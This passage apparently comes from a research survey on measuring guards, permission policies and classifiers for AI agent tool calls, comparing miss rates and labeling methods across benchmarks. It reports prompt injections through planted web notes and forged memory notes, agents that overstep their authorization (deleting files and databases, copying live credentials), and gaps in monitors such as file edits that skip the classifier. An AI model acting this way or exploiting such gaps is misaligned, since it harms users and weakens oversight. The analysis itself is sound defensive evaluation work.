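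The argument checks account for much of ToolFence's security. Removing them raised attack success from 5.1% to 24.0%. Removing the model that adds missing permissions left attack success about the same, but task completion fell to 35.8%, below the unprotected agent's 40.1%.

Li and colleagues also measured something close to recall, using 285 unauthorized and 227 legitimate proposed calls. Checking only the tool caught 11% of the unauthorized calls. Also checking the source of each argument raised this to 19%, then adding the stage of the task raised it to 59%, and adding the number of uses raised it to 98%. None of these checks rejected a legitimate call. But they had added wrong-stage calls and repeated calls to the test set, and these apparently made up most of the 226 calls that the last two checks caught. Of the other 59 unauthorized calls, ToolFence caught 54, or about 92%.

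### Writing the policy by hand

LeanGuard, the rule-based guard in *LEANGUARD*, gets its permissions from a policy that people have reviewed. It allows a call only if at least one rule permits it, every requirement holds, no rule forbids it and all the necessary data are available. The policy for three customer-service domains (retail, airline and telecom) has 45 rules covering 43 tools. Each domain has one rule that permits the use of its tools, one that checks the form of a call, and a set of requirements. This policy expresses its prohibitions as requirements, such as that a ticket must be eligible for cancellation, rather than as separate rules that forbid an action outright.

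Suppose an agent tries to exchange a customer's order. LeanGuard looks up the order's owner and status in the company's database and checks its own log for earlier events, such as the customer's confirmation of this exact exchange. A statement in a tool result that the customer agreed doesn't count as confirmation. A mathematical proof, checked when the policy is built, guarantees that LeanGuard's decisions follow the formal rules.

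Across five Qwen models and two guarded arrangements, LeanGuard stopped 1,702 calls. A call could fall into several groups:

| Reason for stopping the call | Calls | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization failure | 572 | Changing a record without the customer's confirmation |
| Invalid call | 551 | Using a tool that belongs to the customer's own device |
| Missing earlier step | 411 | Acting before identifying the customer |
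| Policy prohibition | 313 | Cancelling a ticket that the rules don't allow the agent to cancel |
| Wrong state | 157 | Returning an order that hasn't arrived |

Technical faults accounted for 72 of the stopped calls. The authorization failures include 338 changes made without confirmation and 268 uses of something the customer didn't own. These add up to 606, so at least 34 calls had both problems.

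LeanGuard stopped far more calls than would have caused harm without it. The researchers replayed 1,390 unguarded runs through the rules and found 33 forbidden calls, in 28 runs, that had changed something. The figure of 33 is a minimum because the replay couldn't check whether customers had consented. The count of stopped calls also includes repeated attempts. When LeanGuard didn't explain its refusals, one model made 271 blocked calls for 141 distinct actions.

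The guard reduced task completion less when it explained its refusals. The agents completed 72.7% of tasks without the guard, 68.9% when it only refused, and 70.9% when it also named the violated rule and gave a hint. The 1.8-point drop with explanations could be due to chance. On retail tasks, completion fell by 7.9 points even with explanations.

The study also ran ToolSafe, Mou and colleagues' system, on the same tasks. A forbidden call took effect in 2.0% of runs without a guard, 1.6% with ToolSafe and none with LeanGuard. But a call counted as forbidden if it broke LeanGuard's own rules, so LeanGuard's perfect result was guaranteed. Measuring its recall would require labels that don't come from its policy.

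### Errors in the permissions and their cost

Comparing a call with a list of permissions is easy when the list is correct. In *The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026), a note planted on a web page led browser agents to approve access to the user's account, or to send the account's billing events to an outside address, in all 73 attack runs. When one model was told that only the user's task could authorize access, 7 of 10 attempts to gain access still succeeded. Hossen then gave the online service a list of what the user's task authorized, fixed before the agent started. The agents sent the unauthorized request in all 70 further runs, and the service rejected every one. It also completed all 73 actions that the user had authorized. These results depend on the service receiving an accurate list.

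People make mistakes when they write lists of permissions. A language model drafted LeanGuard's customer-service rules and people corrected them, but the proof can't detect a rule that still misstates the company's policy. In a medical test, LeanGuard refused to let agents register patients, and most later calls failed because the patient didn't exist. Unlike with a classifier, someone can find the faulty rule and fix it for every future call. LeanGuard's three customer-service policies take up only 583 lines, so a careful person could review them.

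Having a model extract permissions from each request saves that work but introduces the model's errors. All five unauthorized calls that ToolFence missed in the test of 285 came from one task, in which the request itself gave the attacker's account as that of the user's new landlord, so the value came from the right place but was wrong. In long attacks, the reviewing model can also approve overly broad permissions after planted text in several records makes a malicious step look necessary. Li and colleagues' design has the advantages that the first model never reads outside text and that it interprets the request once instead of at every call. These advantages don't help much with vague requests. A person or model still has to decide whether "Clean up the PR" permits a force-push, and if the first model wrongly decides that it does, the software will consistently apply that mistaken permission.

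Shell commands are hard to cover with either kind of list, because a shell command can do almost anything. On DTap, a benchmark of prompt injections, LeanGuard stopped 5,792 calls whose effects it couldn't determine, and 2,728 of them were general shell commands. Developers can replace the shell with narrower tools, or run a command in isolation and check its effects, as CAPER does. Stopping every command that the rules can't model is safe, but it would interrupt programmers so often that they would soon turn the guard off.

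Strict rules can also prevent agents from finishing legitimate work. In LeanGuard's DTap tests, agents were permitted to read data but not to change anything. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the share of harmless tasks completed also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. In telecom, where harmless tasks rarely required changes, completion stayed at about 75% while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. Elsewhere, agents completed fewer harmless tasks largely because they lacked permissions that the tasks needed.

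Sigdel and Baral report an even steeper trade-off in *Guardrails as Infrastructure* (2026). They replayed recorded tool calls, some altered to be unsafe or invalid, through five sets of rules, 45 times each. Checking argument types and listing permitted tools prevented none of the violations. Adding limits on arguments and on the number of calls prevented 59.7%, and adding approvals for risky actions raised this to 68.1%. Task success fell from 35.6% (16 of 45 runs) to 13.3% (6 runs) and then to 6.7% (3 runs).

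This result is a reason for caution about strict rules, but the size of the loss probably doesn't carry over to real agents. The test used recorded calls without a language model, so there was no agent to look for another way to finish a task after a refusal. Even without any rules, nearly two thirds of the runs failed. ToolFence lowered task completion by only 2 points on AgentDojo, where the agent could respond to a refusal and a reviewing model could add a missing permission. For example, an office assistant that can't send the fourteen reminders can still deliver the summary and ask the employee whether to send them.

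## Why do published miss rates for the same classifier differ so much?

A detector's measured miss rate depends on both the detector and the test cases. In 2026, four very different miss rates appeared for the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode. Anthropic reported 17% in March, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported 81% in April, and Anthropic added figures of 11% and 7% in August.

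| Miss rate | Cases it divides by | Version tested |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | 52 real overeager actions from the sessions of Anthropic's employees | March 2026, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the classifier |
| 81% | 142 unsafe actions that an agent attempted on constructed tasks | April 2026 |
| 11% | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands, one in each paid tester's session | Published in August 2026 |
| 7% | Synthetic attacks inserted into real coding runs | Published in August 2026, after Anthropic had strengthened the classifier |

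The figures in the table come from different cases and different versions of the classifier, so they don't show whether it got better or worse. Anthropic didn't name the classifier model behind the figures in its August announcement.

Chance may explain some of the spread, but it can't explain the 81% miss rate. Nine misses among 52 actions give a 95% interval of about 9% to 30% for the true miss rate, which includes the 11% from the tester study.

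### The stress test

Ji and colleagues built their test from ordinary requests with a clear purpose but sometimes unclear limits. They wrote 128 prompts, 32 for each of four tasks: deleting old code branches, cancelling jobs on a computing cluster, restarting unhealthy services and deleting old files from cloud storage. The prompts vary in how explicit the instruction is, how many targets it could match, and whether it concerns a low-impact or a high-impact environment. They range from "cancel the stale job job-dev-4812-a" to a remark that some stale jobs could use attention.

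Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked on each prompt once, in an isolated container with mock command-line tools and files representing the state of the cluster or storage. All but one run finished. Ji and colleagues scored each of the 253 state-changing actions the agent attempted.

To label the actions, they first listed the permitted targets for every prompt, using a fixed rule that the ticket number, owner and environment all had to match the request. For the job above, the agent could cancel `job-dev-4812-a` but not `job-dev-4812-s`, even though it has the same ticket number. Claude Opus then read the conversation and the list and judged whether each action stayed within the list. This gave 142 unsafe actions and 111 safe ones. A human annotator agreed with Opus on 44 of 50 sampled actions.

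| Chore | Unsafe actions | Blocked | Missed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelling jobs | 32 | 15 | 17 | 6 of 57 |
| Deleting stored files | 84 | 6 | 78 | 1 of 4 |
| Deleting branches | 22 | 5 | 17 | 2 of 10 |
| Restarting services | 4 | 1 | 3 | 13 of 40 |
| All | 142 | 27 | 115 | 22 of 111 |

Auto mode missed 115 of 142 unsafe actions, or 81.0%. The 95% confidence interval, which allows for several actions coming from the same prompt, runs from 73.8% to 87.4%. That interval covers sampling error but not the choice of chores. The storage chore supplied 84 of the unsafe actions, and without it the miss rate would be 37 of 58, or 64%.

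The miss rate on the storage chore was so high largely because of file edits. Of the 253 actions, 93 (36.8%) were edits to files in the project folder, which auto mode allows without running the classifier. The agent often couldn't find the command-line tool it expected, so it changed the file that listed the stored objects. Such edits account for 49 of the chore's 78 misses. Ji and colleagues stress that the agent was using the tool it had available, not trying to evade anything.

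In the test, removing an entry from that file counted as deleting the object. Real cloud storage keeps its own records, so editing a local list usually wouldn't delete anything. The problem is more realistic for teams that describe their servers in project files, because other software then changes the live servers to match. Even then, someone normally has to run a command to apply the changes, and that command may go to the classifier.

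### Coverage and recall

Coverage is the share of unauthorized cases that reach the detector at all. If $N$ is the number of unauthorized cases, $N_{\text{seen}}$ the number that reach the detector and $N_{\text{caught}}$ the number that it flags, then end-to-end recall is

$$R_{\text{end}} = \frac{N_{\text{caught}}}{N} = \frac{N_{\text{seen}}}{N} \times \frac{N_{\text{caught}}}{N_{\text{seen}}} = \text{coverage} \times \text{recall on covered cases}$$

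In the stress test, 91 of the 142 unsafe actions reached the classifier, and it blocked 27 of them:

$$R_{\text{end}} = \frac{91}{142} \times \frac{27}{91} = 64.1\% \times 29.7\% = 19.0\%$$

Only unauthorized cases count toward coverage. The 36.8% of actions that skipped the classifier were 93 edits, including 42 harmless ones that do not lower recall. The share of unsafe actions that skipped it happens to be almost the same, 35.9%, but if all 93 edits had been harmless, coverage would have been 100%.

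The classifier missed 64 of the 91 actions it received, or 70.3%. This is the fairer figure to compare with Anthropic's 17%, which measures the classifier's own decisions. Anthropic describes the 17% as the "end to end" result for its deployed pipeline, but "end to end" there refers to the classifier's two stages. Ji and colleagues describe the 17% as a rate on production traffic, but it was measured on a curated set of 52 actions.

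Based on the counts Ji and colleagues report, the classifier's errors seem to have lowered end-to-end recall more than the exemption for file edits, which they call their most consequential finding. If the edits had also gone to the classifier and it had caught the same share of them as of the actions it did review, recall would have risen from 19% to 30%. A perfect classifier would have raised it to 64% even with the edits still exempt.

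The classifier also blocked 22 of the 69 safe actions it received (31.9%), slightly more than the 29.7% of unsafe actions it caught. Pooled across all four chores, it therefore did no better than blocking actions at random. It did better on job cancellation, where it blocked nearly half of the unsafe actions and about a tenth of the safe ones. Most of the false alarms came from service restarts, where the agent retried blocked commands one at a time and each attempt counted as another action.

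The misses seem to happen because Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets close together. Telling them apart often requires facts that the agent learned from a tool, such as who owns a job, and the classifier doesn't receive tool results. Vague wording doesn't seem to explain the misses, since the miss rate was 80.8% for the most explicit instructions, 87.8% for the vaguest, and lowest, at 72.7%, for a level in between.

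Ji and colleagues suspect that the classifier reacts to how sweeping a command looks without checking each target. The miss rate was 94.4% for prompts about a single named target and 77.6% for the broadest prompts. The confidence intervals for these two rates overlap (83.3% to 100% and 65.6% to 88.9%), although the paper says they don't, and it acknowledges that the mix of chores explains part of the trend. Higher stakes also made the classifier flag more actions, both safe and unsafe. From the low-impact to the high-impact environments, its miss rate fell from 88.1% to 74.7% and its false-positive rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%.

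The agent completed 42 of the 128 tasks safely with auto mode on, slightly more than the 38 with all permission checks off.

Anthropic's two posts don't give auto mode's coverage in ordinary use. If 90% of unauthorized calls reached the classifier and it caught 83% of those, end-to-end recall would be about 75%. The formula above assumes that nothing else catches the calls that don't reach the classifier. But according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, some tools always prompt the user instead of going to the classifier, so a full count for the product would add the unauthorized calls that users catch at those prompts.

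Cases can also drop out of a test before anyone scores them. *Ajar* (2026), which compares the privileges that different agent defenses leave open, could test auto mode only inside Claude Code, so the agent had to propose each test call. Sometimes it didn't, and those calls are missing from auto mode's results but not from the other defenses' results. If an agent tends to refuse the most alarming calls, the remaining ones may be harder or easier to judge than the full set.

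*Ajar* also shows how much the position of an instruction matters. The researchers put the test call in the system prompt. When they moved it to the user's message, auto mode allowed every call. A classifier that treats the user's words as permission would be expected to do this, and those calls were arguably no longer unauthorized.

### Dangerous commands shown to paid testers

The 11% comes from an experiment that compared auto mode with people. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, and the testers knew they were in a coding study. They worked in a test environment and approved or refused the agent's permission prompts. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded the tester's answer, and the dangerous command never ran. Anthropic then checked how auto mode handled the same commands.

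| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| All | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Auto mode missed 116 commands, or 11.0%, and the testers missed 910, or 86.4%. (Anthropic published the totals and the counts of 800 and 6; the other two cells follow by subtraction.)

Adding the testers to auto mode would have helped very little, since together they stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. The testers refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so they tended to miss the same commands it did.

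The study is an imperfect comparison with working developers for several reasons. The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose if a command deleted it. A developer with a live database might read more carefully. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, which may have made them more careful than usual. They also refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, so shorter sessions would have produced a higher overall refusal rate.

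The choice of commands probably favored the classifier too. A dangerous command that replaces an unrelated prompt has little to do with the tester's task, so the tester is unlikely to have typed anything that resembles permission for it. The study therefore rarely tests the classifier's tendency to mistake a user's remark for consent.

Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless prompts the testers refused, or how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in the same sessions. Without those numbers, the comparison covers recall only.

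Data from real use suggest that people approve commands by habit. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, so they evidently do object when they see something worth reading. The tester study is good evidence that auto mode catches more than someone clicking through prompts, but it doesn't compare auto mode with a person who reviews each command carefully.

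### Synthetic attacks

Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into real coding runs, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response. The miss rate then fell from 12% to 7%. Those figures combine attacks that Apollo had shown Anthropic with others that it had kept back. On the attacks it had kept back, auto mode caught about half of those it had previously missed but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. If the miss rate on that set also began at 12%, it would have ended at

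$$0.12 \times 0.5 + 0.88 \times 0.02 \approx 7.8\%$$

so most of the improvement seems to carry over to unfamiliar attacks. Anthropic warns that nobody should take the 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, because the attacks are more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

As in Anthropic's March tests, the classifier missed a smaller share of attacks than of overeager actions. Across the published tests, the miss rate rises as the forbidden action gets closer to what the user wanted: 7% for attacks, 11% for unrelated dangerous commands, 17% for overeager actions and 70% for targets almost identical to the permitted ones. The tests differ in too many other ways to prove that this closeness causes the higher miss rates, though that explanation fits how the classifier works.

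An even lower figure comes from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each for Anthropic. No attack succeeded against three recent Claude models with auto mode on. Even with permission prompts and auto mode both off, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models, or about 2 in 2,160 if each of the three faced all 720 attempts. Because the agents resisted nearly every attack on their own, the classifier had almost nothing to catch, and the result doesn't show that its miss rate is zero.

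### What counts as one case

Testers can calculate recall per request, per call, per trajectory or per session, and a session may contain several requests and many calls.

Suppose an agent makes two unauthorized calls in a session, and a detector has 80% recall per call. If its misses are independent, it flags at least one of the calls with probability

$$1 - (1 - 0.8)^2 = 96\%$$

Measured per session, recall is now 96%, although the detector has not improved. With five unauthorized calls in a session, recall would exceed 99.9%. A developer could honestly report either number.

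The gain shrinks when misses are correlated. With recall $r$ per call and a correlation of $\rho$ between the two misses, the probability of at least one flag is

$$1 - \left[(1-r)^2 + \rho\, r(1-r)\right]$$

If a classifier has recall $r = 0.8$ on each unauthorized call, its chance of flagging at least one of two such calls falls from 96% when the detections are uncorrelated ($\rho = 0$) to 88% at $\rho = 0.5$ and 80% at $\rho = 1$. High correlation is plausible because the classifier reads nearly the same conversation each time. If it takes "Clean up the PR" as consent to one force-push, it will probably do the same for the next.

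Catching a later call doesn't help if the first one can't be undone. Suppose each session contains two unauthorized calls, and the detector catches 80% of such calls, with independent misses. In 100 sessions, it would on average flag the first call in 80, miss the first but flag the second in 16, and miss both in 4. Recall per session counts the 16 as successes, but if the first call deletes a database, 20 of the 100 users lose their data. If either call could do the damage, the user is safe only when the detector catches both, which happens in 64 sessions.

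Recall per call also overstates the protection when agents retry, because a persistent agent has to get past the detector only once. Wu and colleagues avoid this problem by counting the tasks that end in harm, though that count also depends on how cautious the agent itself is.

Sometimes it isn't obvious what counts as a single call. In Anthropic's Code Mode, the agent writes a program that can make several tool calls. The classifier reviews the program once before it runs and doesn't review the calls inside it. An evaluator could count the program as one decision or several.

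Gusto, a software company that uses auto mode, finds at least one block in about 10% of its sessions. This is not a false-positive rate, because some of those blocks are presumably correct.

Anthropic also had a model grade whole sessions for harm, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. In 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval, the agent took a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with auto mode. Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so neither is a miss rate. The two groups may also differ in other ways, since users who choose to approve each action may be doing riskier work.

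### Alarms that come too early or too late

A benchmark that labels only whole runs can't show whether a detector would have prevented harm. *ATBench* labels each of its 1,000 completed trajectories safe or unsafe but doesn't label individual steps, so a guard that detects the danger at the second turn gets the same score as one that detects it at the ninth. Some of the trajectories contain a risk that appears early and takes effect only several turns later, and these would be a good test of timing if their steps were labeled.

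The benchmark is still informative for judging finished runs. GPT-5.4 had 87% recall and flagged about 40% of the safe trajectories (calculated from its accuracy and the class counts). AgentDoG, a guard trained on trajectories, had 89% recall but flagged about 61% of the safe ones. Llama 3.1 8B, a small general model, had the highest recall, just under 90%, but flagged about 98% of the safe trajectories. Qwen3Guard flagged two of the 497 unsafe trajectories.

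These results also depend on the benchmark. AgentDoG classified 91.8% of cases correctly on R-Judge, an older set of shorter runs, and 64.0% on ATBench.

Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026), in *StepShield*, measure timing directly. Each harmful run in their benchmark of synthetic coding trajectories has a label for the step at which the agent first breaks its limits. They define the early intervention rate as the share of detected harmful runs in which the first alarm comes at that step or within the next three. Multiplying it by recall gives the share of all harmful runs that the detector catches in time:

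$$\frac{N_{\text{early}}}{N_{\text{detected}}} \times \frac{N_{\text{detected}}}{N_{\text{all}}} = \frac{N_{\text{early}}}{N_{\text{all}}}$$

One guard with 847 pattern-matching rules had 86% recall but an early intervention rate of 0.23, so it caught only about 20% of harmful runs in time. Alarms at random steps would have had a rate of 0.24. Felicia and colleagues call this result the "Forensics Trap", a name that suggests late detection, but more than three quarters of the guard's alarms came before the agent had done anything wrong. Most of these early alarms were false alarms that happened to occur in runs that later turned harmful, and they count as detections when recall is measured by whole runs.

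A three-step window is still generous when the harm is immediate. The paper opens with a coding agent that wiped a startup's production database in July 2025. An alarm two steps after such a deletion would count as early, although the data would already be gone. To save the database, the detector has to flag the deletion before it runs.

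## Who decides which test cases are unauthorized, and do they resemble real ones?

Evaluators score a detector against labels they treat as correct, called the ground truth. These labels are judgments and can be wrong, because whoever made them may have lacked the same facts that the detector lacked.

### What a labeler needs to know

Suppose a reviewer finds an export of the payroll table in last month's log. The log contains the request and the call, but the reviewer also needs to know who typed the request, what that person was permitted to do at the time, and whether a company rule prohibited the export anyway. If the payroll manager has since moved to another department, a reviewer who checks the current staff list will label a proper export as unauthorized. An organization that never wrote its rules down can't supply the permissions that applied when the agent made the call.

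Researchers usually get around this by writing the grants themselves. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, do so for Overeager-Gen, a benchmark that gives coding agents harmless requests and records what else they do. Slightly simplified, an action $a$ counts as overeager if

$$a \notin A \;\land\; (a \text{ changes something} \;\lor\; a \text{ reads something sensitive})$$

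where $A$ is the set of actions that the prompt authorizes, explicitly or implicitly. Software can check the part in brackets. The difficulty is in $A$, because the benchmark's designers have to decide in advance what each prompt implicitly permits.

*SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by many of the same researchers, includes a case that shows how debatable that decision can be. A user asks an agent to migrate an old database and reuse the existing configuration. One file in the folder holds configuration values, including the login details of the live database. Claude Code opened the file and copied the live database's address into the migration script. The benchmark labels the run overeager and treats opening the file as out of scope. Copying live credentials into a script is bad practice either way, but the user did ask the agent to reuse the configuration, so someone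 who reads the request by its purpose could say that opening the file was authorized.

### People, models and programs as judges

A human reviewer, unlike a program, can ask colleagues what they meant. But people are slow, and they judge only the cases they are shown. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) was the only person scoring messages from four coding agents. The first round covered only messages that a text-pattern screen had flagged as possible requests for a person's confirmation. Further rounds brought the total to 28 confirmed requests, of which the screen had found only 7. Dhuri also reversed two first-round labels on re-reading. These labels concern what agents wrote, not whether their calls were authorized, but a reviewer of tool calls who sees only what a filter selects can miss cases in the same way.

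Model judges can read far more cases. In Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, GPT-4o judged whether agents' responses were harmful, and a human annotator scored 400 of the same responses. The two agreed on 86%. Some agreement occurs by chance, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ the share expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.74 between GPT-4o and the person, 0.77 between GPT-4o and a Claude model, and 0.70 between GPT-4o and a Gemini model.

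The result also depended on the cutoff for counting a response as harmful. GPT-4o scored each response from 1 to 5, and Nawal and colleagues counted scores of 3 and above as harmful. With that cutoff, an average of 74.5% of the responses that followed a tool call were harmful across seven models. With a cutoff of 4, the average was 59.5%, and the share for the smallest model fell from 51% to 18%.

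High agreement between judges doesn't show that they are right. Two models that read the same incomplete record can make the same mistake because both lack the same fact. The two models that labeled Wu and colleagues' build-script tasks had the full code and the resulting file changes. If they had seen only the command, they could have been guessing even if they agreed on every label.

Researchers use judgment when they write a programmed check, but not when it scores a run. In one Overeager-Gen scenario, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder that contains some trash and `.env.old`, the only copy of the live system's login details. The check compares the folder before and after the run and reports a violation if that file is gone. It gives the same result every time, and the researchers can revise it without rerunning the agents.

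A check of the final state misses actions that don't change it, such as reading a password or a failed attempt. Qu and colleagues therefore also log the agent's actions. Logging shell commands was not enough, because coding agents have built-in tools that read and edit files without using the shell, so they added a second log for those tools. Dhuri had a similar problem. A filter blocked forbidden requests before they reached a mock service, so the requests never appeared in the service's log, which the scoring code relied on. Dhuri had to count the attempts from other records.

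A person relabeled 50 of the Overeager-Gen runs to test the checks. The checks had flagged every run that the person considered overeager, but only 76% of their flags were correct (the published figures imply 22 correct and 7 false). All the false flags came from one kind of scenario, in which the check fired on an empty record of the final files. Catching all 22 overeager runs is still compatible with a true recall of about 85%. Nine of the benchmark's 24 kinds of overeager action never registered. Qu and colleagues attribute this to agents that announced or intended an overreach but didn't act, and to effects in places the check didn't cover. Only the uncovered effects are real misses, since an agent that doesn't act on an overreach has made no unauthorized call.

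Checks can also be too narrow. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran coding agents under strict security settings and examined runs that were marked as failures even though the agent had reached the goal. On one task, the original check passed none of 36 runs, but it passed 29 after the researchers removed a requirement for incidental details. That check measured task success, but a check for unauthorized changes could have the same flaw. If it required the invoices table to stay byte-for-byte identical, it would flag an agent whose query only updated a "last viewed" date.

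Keyword matching is a crude programmed check. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, tested what agents do when a forged note in their memory claims authority and orders them to delete files. In an early experiment, GPT-4.1-mini appeared to recognize the forgery in 98.7% of runs, yet it deleted the files in 99.3%. The recognition score came from matching ten phrases. When Leong repeated the experiment and kept the full responses, the keywords matched in all 150, but there was no response that both model judges said treated the note as fabricated. Nearly all the responses contained phrases like "there is no indication that this is a fabricated authority claim," which deny the forgery.

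### How a few wrong labels can ruin a recall figure

Suppose an agent makes a million tool calls, 1,000 of them unauthorized. Reviewers find all 1,000, but they also mislabel 0.5% of the authorized calls, or 4,995, as unauthorized. A detector with 83% recall and a 0.4% false-positive rate processes the same million calls.

| | Calls | Flagged by the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized, correctly labeled | 1,000 | 830 |
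| Authorized, labeled unauthorized by mistake | 4,995 | 20 |
| All calls labeled unauthorized | 5,995 | 850 |

The detector's apparent recall is 850 out of 5,995, or about 14%. It works as well as before, but five in six of the calls counted as unauthorized were actually authorized.

If $p$ is the share of "unauthorized" labels that are correct, and the reviewers' mistakes have nothing to do with the detector's, then

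$$R_{\text{apparent}} = pR + (1-p)F$$

In this example $p$ is only about 17%, because authorized calls outnumber unauthorized ones by 999 to 1. At that ratio, even a tiny error rate on authorized calls produces more wrong labels than there are unauthorized calls. To keep apparent recall at 80% or more, the reviewers could mislabel at most about 38 of the 999,000 authorized calls.

The other results would not reveal the problem, because the detector's apparent precision (17.6%) is close to its true precision (17.2%) and its false-positive rate stays at 0.4%. Someone who saw only these numbers would conclude that the detector raises few false alarms but misses almost everything.

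The remedy takes fairly little work, because a second reviewer needs to recheck only the 5,995 calls labeled unauthorized, not the whole million. If that reviewer also keeps every call that really was unauthorized and makes independent mistakes at the same 0.5% rate, about 25 wrong labels remain and apparent recall rises to 81%. Assuming independence is optimistic, though, because many of the wrong labels will concern calls like the force-push after "Clean up the PR," which a second reviewer may misread for the same reason as the first.

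Labeling errors distort recall much less when the test set contains more unauthorized cases. If half of 1,000 test calls are unauthorized, a 0.5% error rate adds two or three wrong labels, and measured recall is 82.6%. This is an advantage of the artificial mix in most benchmarks.

Reviewers can also overlook unauthorized calls. If they do so at random, apparent recall barely changes, because the calls they do find are a fair sample. But they may well overlook the same calls as the detector, for instance because those calls look routine. Suppose reviewers overlook half of the 170 calls that the detector missed and make no other mistakes. Apparent recall is then 830 out of 915, or 91%. Labeling mistakes can therefore make a detector look much worse than it is, or somewhat better if reviewers overlook the same calls as the detector.

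### One set of runs, three rates

People may agree on what an agent did but disagree on whether it was unauthorized. Leong gave 50 differently worded forged notes to 29 models, ten times each, and kept 14,294 valid trials. The agent had a tool for deleting everything in a directory, and its memory also contained a genuine record that protected the directory `/workspace/project`. None of the forged notes named a directory, so the agent had to choose one. In most of the trials that put the protected files at risk, it chose the parent directory, `/workspace`.

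Before collecting the data, Leong set a rule that counted a deletion only if the call contained the protected path itself. A call to delete `/workspace` therefore scored as no deletion, although on a real computer it would normally delete the protected directory too. Leong later applied two other rules to the same trials.

| What counts as a deletion | Trials that count | Average rate across models |
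|---|---|---|
| A delete call that contains the protected path | 164 | 1.21% |
| A delete call on the protected directory, anything inside it, or a directory above it | 1,823 | 12.9% |
| Any delete call | 2,851 | 20.2% |

These rates measure how often the agents tried to delete something, not a detector's recall, since these trials didn't test a detector. But the choice of rule would affect recall just as strongly, because it determines which cases a detector should have caught. A hypothetical detector that flags only delete calls containing the protected path would have 100% recall under the narrowest rule, 9% under the rule that includes parent directories, and 6% if every delete call counted.

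The rule that includes parent directories seems the most sensible, since the point of the record was to keep the files. But Leong chose it after seeing the data, when a researcher can choose a rule for the result it gives. The rule also treats a call without a directory as referring to the whole workspace, and excluding those calls would lower the figure from 12.9% to 11.2%. Counting every delete call is too broad for judging whether the protected files were at risk, because it includes calls on unrelated temporary folders. Leong reports all three figures, whereas the first version of the paper gave only the 1.21%.

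A rule also has to cover runs in which nothing happened. In another of Leong's experiments, all 500 original trials of GPT-5.5 were technical errors that the software had recorded as decisions not to delete. When Leong asked Gemini 3 Flash Preview to carry out plainly authorized deletions, it made none in 50 trials when the request was presented in one particular format. The model's perfect record against forged notes in that format therefore doesn't show whether it can resist them.

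### Where the unauthorized cases come from

Anthropic collected its 52 overeager actions from real work. Most researchers instead build situations that produce more cases.

Overeager-Gen has 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs with four coding agents. Each scenario contains at least one trap, such as a file with the only copy of the login details. The software tests each candidate scenario with two scripted agents, one cautious and one reckless, and admits it only if the reckless agent triggers traps that the cautious one avoids.

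Qu and colleagues found that agents overstepped more often when the prompt didn't state the scope of the user's consent. They tested 76 pilot scenarios, each with two prompts that differed only in whether they included this statement. Claude Code, running the model GLM-4.6, overstepped in 0.0% of runs with the statement and 17.1% without it. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate rose from 3.9% to 15.8%. In the larger benchmark, where many other features also varied, removing the statement raised the GLM-4.6 rate by only 2.6 percentage points. The researchers had selected the pilot scenarios by hand, so they regard the pilot figures as an upper limit.

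Explicit prompts affect detectors as well as agents. A prompt that spells out what the agent may and may not touch puts much of the agent's authorization in the text, where a classifier can find it. Real users rarely write such prompts. A test set full of them would contain fewer unauthorized actions, and those that remained would probably be easier to detect than the ones in an ordinary office.

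The rate also depends on the agent software. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model in both, it was 1.1% in OpenHands, which tends to ask before continuing, and 27.7% in Claude Code, which ran without its permission checks. A detector tested on one agent's mistakes may face quite different mistakes when it monitors another agent.

SNARE does more to elicit unauthorized actions. It divides its scenarios into 120 groups by the kind of overreach and the way the user expresses permission. After each batch of runs, it updates its estimate of how often each group triggers an overreach and favors the groups with the highest estimates. It also adds one or two small nudges to each scenario, in the prompt or the files. Across 10,000 runs with 20 combinations of agent and model, 19.51% of runs were overeager. The rate for individual combinations ranged from 4.80% to 57.20%.

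Since the method looks for scenarios that make agents overstep, 19.51% isn't an estimate of how often they do so in normal work. The steering has limits, because each of the 24 kinds of overreach gets at least 15 of the 500 runs per combination, which accounts for 360 of them. Even so, it changes the mix of cases, and recall depends on the mix. If $w_j$ is the share of unauthorized cases of kind $j$ and $R_j$ the detector's recall on that kind, then

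$$R = \sum_j w_j R_j$$

If a detector catches 95% of credential leaks and 60% of unwanted deletions, its recall is 88% on a test set of 80% leaks and 20% deletions, but 67% if those proportions are reversed. SNARE steers separately for each combination of agent and model, so the mix can differ even between its own sets of positive cases.

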